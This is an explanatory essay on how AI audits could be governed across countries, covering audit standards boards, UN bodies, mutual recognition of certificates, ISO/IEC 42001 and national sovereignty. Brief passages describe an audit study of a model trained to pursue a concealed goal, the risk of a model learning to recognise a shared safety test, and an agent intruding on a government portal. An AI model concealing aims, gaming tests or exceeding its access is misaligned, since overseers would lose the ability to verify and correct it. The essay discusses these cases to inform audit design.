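A certifier of countries would need to know what a good AI audit looks like, and that changes quickly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board to keep track of it. The paper distinguishes standards for AI systems from standards for audits, and the board would maintain the audit standards. For a hospital's AI assistant, a system standard might be that it must not name a dose until it has the patient's weight. An audit standard might require the auditor to test the version the hospital uses.

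Manheim and colleagues argue for a board rather than a published document because the products change so fast. In less than a year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then added image input and image generation. An audit standard written for the original chatbot would have missed most of what the later one could do. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. Until early 2023, people assumed that models that only produced text could not carry out projects with many steps. Then a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to attempt such projects. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this.

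Fixed tests also lose their value when developers can see them in advance. OpenAI, for example, had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI. Manheim and colleagues point out that such access can invalidate a benchmark even if the developer never trains on the answers.

Under the proposal, the board would promote audits of the whole development process. Someone who tampers with training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model, so an auditor has to examine the data and how the developer handled it. The developer could also record before training what it expects the model to be able to do. If the finished model can do much more, the developer understands the model less well than it thought, and the auditor has a reason to look further.

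The board would also try to change how companies treat safety. One model is US aviation, where regulators' assessments include employees' views of their employer's safety culture. Other models are financial auditors, who see a company's internal records and keep them confidential, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which inspects drug makers regularly and publishes the results. Medicines also show the risk of differing national standards, which have caused needless duplication and harmed consumers, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

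All of this is argument by analogy, since no such board for AI has a record to examine. A regulator, a court or an insurer would also have to insist on audits that follow the board's standards. Otherwise, a developer could hire an auditor who ignored them.

### What a global audit would cover

The International Panel on the Information Environment's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) reports that current audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence. Sixteen experts from fields including computer science, data journalism and Indigenous data sovereignty worked on the framework.

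The framework has four main requirements. Auditors must be independent and qualified to judge social and environmental risks as well as technical ones. They must have full access to models, data and documentation. They must take account of different cultures and conditions, particularly in poorer countries. Their findings and recommendations must be public. IPIE also wants auditors to go beyond verifying developers' claims and examine the whole supply chain, from the mining of rare earths in Africa to the development of models in Asia.

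For the medication assistant, this would mean asking how nurses in Kenya actually use it, who labelled its training data and under what conditions. Even audits that cover social and environmental harm tend to miss some of these questions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), a notice of the panel's report, names insecure work and Indigenous peoples' control over their data as neglected subjects.

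Supporters of common standards disagree about what the standards should be for. The Paris signatories put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first, while IPIE's panel is at least as concerned with inequality, labour and the environment. An audit that covered everything would be slow and expensive, but a narrow one might overlook the harms that matter most to many of the countries being asked to accept it. IPIE also wants findings made public, whereas the Paris signatories promise to publish only what is not sensitive.

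IPIE offers its framework to governments, developers, researchers and advocates, but it cannot enforce it. A developer that published only two of its auditor's five findings would fall short of the framework but face no consequences.

### The United Nations

Only the United Nations offers almost every country a seat. A UN advisory body stressed this in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries took part in all of them. The 118 are better evidence of exclusion than the seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries. But signing a declaration gives a country little practical help. Kenya was not one of the 118, because it had signed the declaration of the 2023 AI summit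 at Bletchley Park, but it still had nothing like the British testing institute.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Each year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policies. The Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

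Neither body can audit a developer or set a binding standard. They could still help governments agree on what the risks are, since governments that disagree about whether a risk exists are unlikely to agree on a test for it. In a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposes that countries agree on some practical matters before the 2027 meeting, including shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in several languages. It presents these as steps towards recognising each other's tests and audits, so shared terms could also be useful to people who do not want a central authority.

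In 2024, the UN's advisers did not recommend a new agency with enforcement powers, but they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. Signatories of the Call could argue that the incidents of 2026 have brought that point closer, but the United States rejects new bodies of this kind.

### Objections to a central body

Critics doubt that such a body could keep up. International standards organisations often take about three years to produce a standard, and in that time a developer may release several generations of models. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, suggests keeping formal standards for well-understood matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leaving newer problems to less formal groups that draft shared risk categories and test methods.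 Manheim and colleagues' permanent board is another answer. Both answers are fairly convincing for rules about record-keeping or an auditor's independence, which do not depend much on the latest model, but they are weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, where delay does the most damage.

A related worry is that a badly designed body would be hard to repair. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes and found that a central body can carry more political weight, avoid duplicated work and spare poorer countries the cost of following many separate forums. But the paper also warned that a bad design, once fixed in place, could be worse than fragmentation.

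It also described a choice between breadth and depth. A body that wants every country as a member may have to require very little of each. The Hiroshima reports and the qualifications in the Paris text both suggest that this happens in practice. Supporters reply that an international standard can be a minimum. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the EU could keep its stricter rules while a country with none would have to introduce some. That works only if governments don't treat the minimum as the most they can require, and a developer that had met the international standard would have a good argument against any country that asked for more.

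Companies might also gain too much influence over the body. They have much of the expertise and nearly all of the access, and at Paris they joined governments in promising to establish the common framework. Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility, and prefer an independent body with continuing input from the public and others whom AI affects. They concede that companies have captured regulators in the pharmaceutical industry, an industry they use as a model. A captured international body would do more harm than a captured national one, because its mistakes would apply everywhere. But a small country's regulator, with a handful of staff and one large company to oversee, may be easier to capture than an organisation watched by many members. Nobody has tested either possibility for AI. Publishing audit findings, as IPIE demands, would help in both cases, because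 outsiders could see when an auditor had been too lenient.

The most serious difficulty may be inspection. A body that certifies countries could read the laws of the United States and interview its officials, and still not know whether a developer had hidden a bad test result from those officials. It could ask for samples of the regulator's work, as ICAO's auditors do with aviation authorities, but it would see only what the regulator had seen. Inspectors with direct access to developers could learn more, but they could also leak trade secrets or knowledge of how to misuse a model, and governments that regard frontier AI as a military asset are unlikely to admit them.

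Supporters can answer that international bodies often start with few powers and acquire more. ICAO did, but it began work in 1947 and did not require safety audits of its members until 1999.

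## The case for recognising each other's audits

A country can accept an AI audit from Singapore instead of requiring its own, without waiting for a new international body. Supporters of mutual recognition want countries to do this for each other under agreed conditions. They doubt that governments will ever adopt a single AI law, but countries with different laws often need the same facts. Kenya and Singapore might punish a wrong dose differently, yet both need to know how often an AI medication assistant gives one.

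### Who asks for it

Costa Rica made the most prominent request for mutual recognition, on 7 July 2026, the second day of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its representative said the world needed a common way to prove that people were putting AI principles into practice, rather than more principles, according to the UN transcript. Costa Rica calls its proposal "minimal viable interoperability", and it begins with shared terms and risk categories. The eventual aim is for countries to recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates, with each country moving at a pace its institutions can manage.

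A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared mutual recognition of audits to travel adapters, which let a laptop work abroad even though the sockets differ, and called harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary". An EU official disagreed, arguing that flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue produce templates for mutual recognition. UNECE, a UN regional commission that works on trade rules, offers governments a voluntary framework for products with embedded AI, partly to remove redundant checks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls for standards bodies to make certification a "unifying layer" over different national rules.

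None of this is binding. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes of the Geneva meeting, which include closing the AI divide and protecting children but not the recognition of audits.

### Results, certificates and whole legal regimes

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore puts 1,000 dosing questions to the medication assistant, which answers 970 correctly. Kenya could accept that number and decide for itself whether 97 percent is good enough. Whether a Kenyan laboratory would get the same number is a separate question. Under the OECD's agreement on chemical test data, governments similarly accept each other's laboratory data and draw their own conclusions about the chemical.

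If Kenya accepted a Singaporean certificate, it would be accepting an auditor's judgment that the assistant meets a standard. Kenya could still choose the standard, provided auditors in Singapore knew how to check against it.

Recognising another country's whole legal regime goes much further than recognising its audits. Under an arrangement that Australia and New Zealand began in 1998, a shop in one country can generally sell goods that are lawful in the other, even if they don't meet its own country's product rules. Under a similar arrangement, Kenya would admit the assistant simply because Singapore does. Costa Rica's proposal covers only tests, audits and certificates, so each country remains free to ban a product that has passed all of them.

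### How an audit crosses a border

Suppose the Singapore company hires a local auditor and wants Kenya to accept the result. The two countries first need a shared technical standard, so that the auditor checks something both of them care about. Singapore's accreditation body then has to accredit the auditor.

But Kenya has no particular reason to trust Singapore's accreditation body, so accreditation bodies evaluate each other. Until the end of 2025 they did so through two networks, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced both, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Global ACI is a non-profit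 registered in New Zealand. Regional groups still support the evaluations.

The procedure is fairly demanding. Under the *IAF-ILAC Multilateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2025), a team of evaluators visits each accreditation body about every four years, preferably for a full week. The team reads a sample of files and watches the body assess an auditor. Most of the team must be new since the last visit, and the evaluators cannot make the final decision. If the body does not correct serious faults, the regional group can suspend it for up to six months or expel it.

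Even after a good evaluation, Kenya's regulator is obliged to accept a certificate only if Kenyan law requires it. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), sent to regulators that April, contains a model clause for this purpose. A regulator that adopts the clause requires certificates to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the joint arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope".

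IAF's *Scopes*, an archived list, distinguishes certificates that are "equally reliable", because the certifiers follow the same rules, from those that are "equivalent", because the certified companies also meet the same standard. It lists certificates for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 as equivalent. It does not include ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, although Global ACI may have added it since IAF closed.

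Kenya's accreditation service had joined the arrangement for information-security certificates by October 2025, according to IAF's *GA Resolutions*, so the country already has people who know how to check a certifier.

One accreditation does not yet seem to be enough in the AI market. The British certifier BSI (2026) announced in March that it had obtained American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its British and Dutch accreditations for the same standard. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the system's principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". BSI would have had less reason to obtain three accreditations if customers and regulators fully believed that.

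Kenya also needs a way to quickly stop accepting audits. The regional group could take months to suspend Singapore's accreditation body, so a sensible agreement would let Kenya's regulator refuse a particular certificate, or everything from a particular auditor, while others investigate.

### The arithmetic for ten countries

If ten countries each require their own audit, a developer has to undergo ten audits for every model. The countries could instead agree to recognise each other's audits, either in pairs, which would take 45 agreements, or through one arrangement that all ten join. Either way the developer needs only one audit, but the joint arrangement is much easier to extend. The European network of accreditation bodies had 44 signatories to its joint agreement at the end of 2023 (EA, 2024). Linking 44 members in pairs would take 946 agreements.

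The comparison makes the joint arrangement look better than it is. Not all 45 pairs matter. If only two of the ten countries had frontier developers, just 17 pairs would include either of them. A country can also recognise foreign audits without any agreement, as Britain does for many products that carry the EU's CE mark. The joint arrangement also takes work to maintain. Ten accreditation bodies on a four-year cycle need ten peer evaluations per cycle, and probably few people can judge an AI auditor.

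The count also treats nine of the ten audits as waste. Suppose each audit has an even chance of finding a particular fault and the auditors work independently. Ten audits would then miss the fault about once in a thousand cases, while a single audit would miss it half the time. Real auditors share methods and blind spots, so the true difference is smaller, but further audits would still catch some faults that the first one missed. Regulators who recognise each other's audits would therefore have to ensure that some of the savings are spent on improving the one remaining audit.

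### What an ISO certificate covers

AI companies already have a certificate that customers recognise in many countries. AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM are all certified under ISO/IEC 42001, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. The standard, which dates from December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong.

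All of this concerns the company's management system, meaning its policies and procedures. When Canada accredited its first certifier for the standard, Sartoretto (2025) contrasted this approach with assessing a single tool in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. The developer of the medication assistant's model could follow every procedure and be correctly certified, yet still release a model that misreads decimal commas, so the certificate would be of little help to a nurse.

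A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to make audits under ISO/IEC 42001 more consistent. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of its clauses in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. A certifier may not both advise a client on managing AI and certify that client, and it may not subcontract the certification work.

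The client may withhold source code or raw data as confidential. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without them, and if it cannot, the audit does not go ahead. This rule is reasonable, but it allows two valid certificates to rest on quite different amounts of evidence.

The checklist also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and says that an audit of a management system "is not a legal compliance audit". Certification lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each of the first two. The company must promptly tell the certifier about changes that could affect its management system. The checklist's examples include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not the release of a new model.

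### Europe's own standards

The EU is writing separate standards for its AI Act. When the European Commission formally recognises one of these "harmonised" standards, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary.

The Commission asked for these standards in 2023, but the work fell well behind schedule. CEPA reports that the first appeared in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission recognises it. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports that some European organisations complained at a 2026 conference that they could not comply properly with the act without the promised standards.

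An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for meeting the European standard for the EU AI Act. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the ISO standard mainly covers how an organisation works, while the act regulates individual AI systems and emphasises product safety. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Europe has added its own standard even though an international one exists, so a country that wants its audits to count there will have to train auditors in both.

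The AI Act allows an assessment body in a non-EU country to do the work of a European notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the assessment body meets equivalent requirements.

### One audit for five regulators

Medical devices offer the closest working precedent. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer undergoes one audit that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use. The program began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017.

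The manufacturer hires a private auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. The auditor checks the manufacturer's quality system against ISO 13485, an international standard for medical devices, and then the extra requirements of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. It grades faults on a common scale from 1 to 5 and must report the most serious findings to the regulators within five working days. The regulators jointly supervise the auditing organisations and sometimes observe their audits.

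Each regulator still decides how to use the audit under its own law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it in place of routine inspections, but sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. Canada has required the audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. Singapore and South Korea take part as affiliates, while the EU is only an observer.

The regulators evaluated the pilot against criteria they had set in advance and concluded that the programme was viable. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own project, and they mainly assessed whether the audits worked as planned and produced reports they could use. The evaluation did not show that patients came to less harm. When Canada made the programme compulsory, small manufacturers complained about the cost, and the regulators later shortened the audits for some of them.

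An AI version could handle some of the differences between Illinois, California and the EU in the same way. An auditor would examine a developer once and then work through a short list of extra questions for each law. The regulators would have to decide who may see the report, which is harder for AI because the laws conflict on confidentiality.

The single audit covers the manufacturer's quality system, and each country still decides separately whether to approve the device. The best precedent for mutual recognition therefore supports accepting other countries' audits of an organisation, but gives much less support to accepting their conclusions about a model.

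### What trade agreements have achieved

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must already accept the results of foreign conformity assessments for goods "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A country that is not satisfied can refuse, so governments that want a firmer commitment negotiate separate agreements.

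Mutual recognition has had mixed results. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six areas. It worked for telecommunications equipment. The part on electrical safety broke down because the US workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories under its own procedures, and the part on medical devices never became fully operational. The two sides had to renegotiate the part on inspections of medicine factories. The FDA then assessed the inspectorates of the EU countries one by one and finished in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed. It now routinely relies on their inspections.

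Where such agreements do operate, they seem to increase trade. *Regionalism in Standards* (2008), by the economists Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo, found that mutual recognition promoted trade fairly consistently, unless an agreement limited the benefit to goods made in the member countries. In that case, members traded more with each other and less with everyone else. An AI agreement that accepted only audits of models developed by its members could have a similar effect. However, trade figures do not measure the quality of the recognised audits.

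The medicines case is probably the most relevant to AI. Both sides had experienced inspectors, a long history of cooperation and factories that stayed in one place, yet they took two decades to recognise each other's inspections. That would be too slow for AI, where a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

### When standards differ

Recognition works only if the audits check roughly the same things. At the Geneva session, a speaker from the IT company Infosys described an attempt to use AI to match the requirements of different rules. It showed that transparency under an ISO standard means a model must be explainable, while under the EU act it means a company must keep logs and other evidence. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates complained that no two regulators mean the same thing by high-risk AI. By contrast, Japan found far more similarities than differences when it compared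 the G7's Hiroshima framework with a Southeast Asian one for advanced models. But both frameworks are voluntary, and it is easier to agree on rules that carry no fines.

Supporters can reply that countries don't need to recognise everything at once. They could begin where their rules already overlap, such as on whether a developer keeps proper records, secures its model weights and repeats its safety tests after an update. Each country would keep its own checks for the rest. This seems right to a point, but the arrangement would leave out the most important and most expensive tests, at least at first.

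### When one auditor is weak

Suppose auditors in nine of the ten countries would catch a dangerous fault 90 percent of the time, and auditors in the tenth only 30 percent. If each country runs its own audits, the tenth country's weak ones mostly endanger that country, but under mutual recognition a developer can take a model with the fault to the tenth country and have a 70 percent chance of getting it into all ten. Faveri and colleagues call such behaviour "venue shopping".

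In the EU, a certificate from one notified body allows a manufacturer to sell a medical device throughout the single market. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer of breast implants. The company was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland was a large and respected certifier, so avoiding obviously bad auditors would not have prevented this.

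The EU kept mutual recognition but tightened the checks. From 2013 it called for unannounced visits to manufacturers, and joint teams from the Commission and several member states began inspecting the certifiers. AI regulators could copy both measures. They could also require a developer to disclose every audit it starts, so it could not quietly abandon a strict auditor for a lenient one.

These safeguards depend on enough competent people, and AI auditing is a new field. In ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), BSI, which sells accredited audits, warned of a "wild west" of audit services. Even under ISO/IEC 42006, the leader of an AI audit team may for up to two years count information-security audit experience in place of AI audit experience. Pakistan's delegate in Geneva worried that receiving countries would have to accept safety assurances they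 could not verify themselves.

The right to suspend acceptance gives countries that accept foreign audits some protection. In March 2019, after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft while the American authority that had certified it still considered it safe. Because European regulators had kept their own engineers, they could carry out their own review before letting it fly again. Kenya could suspend its acceptance of an AI audit just as easily, but without its own experts it would struggle to know when to suspend or resume it.

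Recognition can also end for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Until May 2021, Swiss manufacturers of medical devices could sell in the EU under a mutual recognition agreement. Then talks on a broader political treaty collapsed, the EU declined to update the agreement, and Swiss companies had to meet the requirements for foreign manufacturers, even though their devices had not changed. Switzerland still accepted European certificates because its hospitals needed the products.

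## The case for leaving audits to each country

Swiss device makers lost their easy access to the EU market because it depended on an agreement that the EU could stop updating. Supporters of national control would rather a country's AI safety checks not depend on foreign governments. They want each country to decide which AI risks it accepts, who audits them and what happens after a bad result.

The current US government is the most powerful supporter of this view. In a 2025 statement at the UN, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and therefore "must be local". He added, "We totally reject global governance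 of AI." President Trump was still opposing "any form of globalist regulation" on 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

### What the G20 ministers agreed

The United States chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2026. Before ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said the US would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development" (Rozen, 2026). Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

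In the statement they adopted the next day, the G20 ministers asked each government to make its own policies for emerging technologies and "preserve national sovereignty", though governments could still take part in international discussions. They repeated this wording in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments aim to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and write new ones only for gaps.

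The US got less than it had asked for. Neither text mentions new oversight bodies, although TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) presented the result as a win for Washington. Nineteen days later, Australia and the European Commission signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which includes a request to explore an international institution, so they evidently saw no conflict. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, expects governments to cite its wording when they act at home.

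The American position at home was also less settled than the speeches suggested. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the administration was debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the president, opposed the idea and told the ministers that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

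### Who answers for the risk

People can agree on what an audit found and still disagree about what to do. Suppose an audit finds that an AI medication assistant gets 3 percent of doses wrong. It may still be safer than an exhausted nurse with an old handbook in a rural clinic, but it probably isn't safer than the pharmacists in a hospital that has one on every ward. Supporters of national control think the decision to allow it should belong to politicians whom local voters can remove, with advice from regulators who know the local hospitals.

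The economist Dani Rodrik argued in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011) that countries cannot fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy. He favored giving up some integration to keep the other two. Under an AI treaty with its own inspectors, voters would have to accept decisions by officials they did not elect and could not dismiss.

But national control also leaves many people without a vote on decisions that affect them. By Kratsios's own figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States, so they have no say in electing the government with direct power over the developers. A Kenyan minister, for example, can at most keep an American AI assistant out of Kenyan hospitals.

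Supporters can reply that the power to refuse a product is valuable, and that a small country might have little influence in an international body anyway. This is a fair answer for products a country chooses to buy, but it doesn't help much with the breach of Australia's health-spending portal, because the Australian government had not chosen to let OpenAI's agent in.

Voters also need to know which tests their government has chosen to hold it to account for them. The White House kept its framework for reviewing frontier models private, so American voters could not find out what the tests were. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the framework amounted to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

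### National security and secrecy

Some test results are dangerous to share. For example, an evaluator checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may have to record which steps the model got right. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* assigned such evaluations to CAISI, working with agencies that specialise in weapons and cyberattacks. The administration expected the risks in American models to preview what foreign adversaries would soon have.

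A government may also want time to protect itself before other countries test a new model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

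The request delayed a second opinion from an allied country whose computers also needed protection. Anthropic responded that it was working with the government to give international partners access as quickly as possible. A delay of a few days would matter little, but a few weeks might use up most of the time a foreign tester had to find a fault before release.

There are strong reasons to keep tests of cyberattacks and weapons secret, but such tests are a small part of AI auditing. Those reasons do not justify a developer hiding how often a medication assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms.

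### Learning from rival rules

Nobody yet knows which will prevent the most harm: Illinois's audits of companies, the EU's model evaluations or China's bank of test questions. If each government tries its own method, the others can copy whatever works. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic version of this argument in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The G20 ministers similarly aim to revise their regulations using data from real-world tests.

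This is probably the best argument for national control, because it makes ignorance about auditing a reason to let countries differ. But governments can only learn from experiments whose results they can see. China's regulator does not share its test results, the EU may release only summaries, and Illinois's audits will not appear until 2028, and then only in redacted form.

The results also have to be comparable. Suppose an auditor in Illinois reports twelve departures from a developer's safety framework, while a Chinese test finds that 94 percent of the same model's answers are acceptable. No one could tell from those two figures which check was better.

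Even with full publication, the results of different audit regimes would be harder to compare than those of Brandeis's laboratories, because a fix prompted by one audit can reach users everywhere. Suppose the Illinois auditor finds that the developer skipped its safety tests after an update. The developer runs them, discovers that the model misreads decimal commas and corrects it for every user, including those in Kenya, which audited nothing. A researcher who then compared wrong doses in Kenya and Illinois might see no difference and conclude that the Illinois audit was useless. Accident figures will not soon show which audits work either, because there are only about five frontier developers and serious accidents are rare.

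Kenya's free benefit could also discourage other countries from trying demanding audits. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that politicians may experiment too little when other governments can wait and copy their successes. A country that pays for a demanding audit, and annoys developers by requiring it, takes on most of the burden, but every country can use what it learns.

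Regulators could partly avoid this problem by giving several audit teams the same model with a planted fault and comparing which teams find it. Anthropic researchers ran a small exercise of this kind for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams uncovered the aim. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

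One exercise with four teams is weak evidence about national audit regimes, but it shows how to compare them usefully. Governments would need to share test cases, agree on what counts as finding a fault and publish the scores. The argument that countries can learn from each other's different rules therefore supports different rules with common reporting much more strongly than it supports leaving each country entirely to itself.

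### The danger of fixing the wrong standard

A mistake in an international standard can mislead every country at once, while a mistake in a national standard does most of its damage in one. Roberta Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) argues that something like this happened in banking under the Basel accords, which set common rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. The rules treated mortgages and highly rated securities as safer than ordinary business loans, which encouraged banks in many countries to make similar investments. When those investments lost value in the financial crisis, the banks got into trouble at the same time.

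An AI standard could fail in the same way. If every country relied on the same safety test, a model that had learned to recognise the test could pass everywhere. Testing methods are also immature. When the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its areas of agreement on automated tests in February 2026, it included a list of open questions.

Banking also shows why governments wanted common rules. Before the first Basel accord in 1988, American and British regulators worried that stricter capital rules at home would disadvantage their banks against Japanese competitors. AI regulators could face the same pressure to relax their audits. Waiting for the science to mature is risky too. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time a technology's harms are plain, it may be too entrenched to change easily.

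Romano proposed keeping the Basel rules but letting countries depart from them, subject to review by other regulators and continued monitoring of the effects. An AI version might set minimum standards for record-keeping and incident reports while letting countries try different tests.

### Whose interests common rules would serve

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries. The worry is reasonable because a large developer can afford to send staff to every standards meeting and a start-up cannot. A company that helps write a standard may also write its existing practices into it as requirements.

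However, separate national audits can favour large companies even more. If an audit costs $200,000 and ten countries each require one, the bill is $2 million. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $2 billion, and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Supporters of national control can answer that many countries would require no audit, but this would help large firms as well as small ones. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) observed that the American goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American.

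Rival blocs raise a similar worry. The White House complained in the Action Plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that the spread of Beijing's approach would make exporting easier for Chinese companies and raise costs for American ones. At the G20 meeting, China asked for the UN to have the main role in setting AI standards.

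But the United States also wants its own rules to spread. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the American executive order on AI exports is meant to get US technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. The administration can say that buyers are free to decline an export package, whereas a treaty binds its members. However, in its Action Plan it proposed using trade rules and tariffs against allies that supply adversaries with technology the US has restricted. Washington evidently treats sovereignty as a strong reason to oppose international oversight of American developers, but not as a limit on its own export policy.

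### The Brussels effect

Another argument for doing without a treaty is that a large market's rules can spread on their own. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. A company that wants European customers must follow EU law, and it may follow the same rules everywhere because one version of its product is cheaper to make. Foreign governments may also copy the law. Bradford expects the effect to be strongest where the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is capable and strict, customers cannot easily move elsewhere, and the company cannot cheaply separate its European business from the rest.

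Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and judged that parts of the EU's planned rules were likely to spread in both ways. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so if it makes its model safer in order to satisfy the EU's AI Office, users in Kenya probably benefit too.

However, companies can separate markets more easily than this suggests. In September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images. A developer can also switch off a feature in one country or add a warning in another. Political pressure can also weaken the original rules, and the EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

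Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that Europe and the United States often end up addressing the same safety concerns. This could reflect European influence, but both may simply have reacted to the same incidents.

The Brussels effect has a further limit for audits, because a safer model can reach Kenya without the evidence that it is safer. Kenya has no right to read the model reports that the AI Office receives, so Illinois's redacted audits might be more useful abroad. The Brussels effect is also hard to reconcile with the argument from democracy, because Kenyans who live under rules made in Brussels had no vote on them, just as they would have no vote on rules made by an international body.

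### The cooperation that supporters accept

Even the Trump administration wants some international cooperation. CAISI, which is part of NIST, belongs to the International Network. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says CAISI wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and evaluation methods based on "gold-standard measurement science". In December 2025, CAISI brought the network's members and industry representatives together in San Diego to discuss automated tests.

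CAISI intends to use the network to advance American interests. But a sound method for measuring a model's error rate is useful to Kenya no matter who promotes it, and Kenya can still decide for itself which error rates to accept. The US can therefore support shared measurement methods while rejecting common rules.

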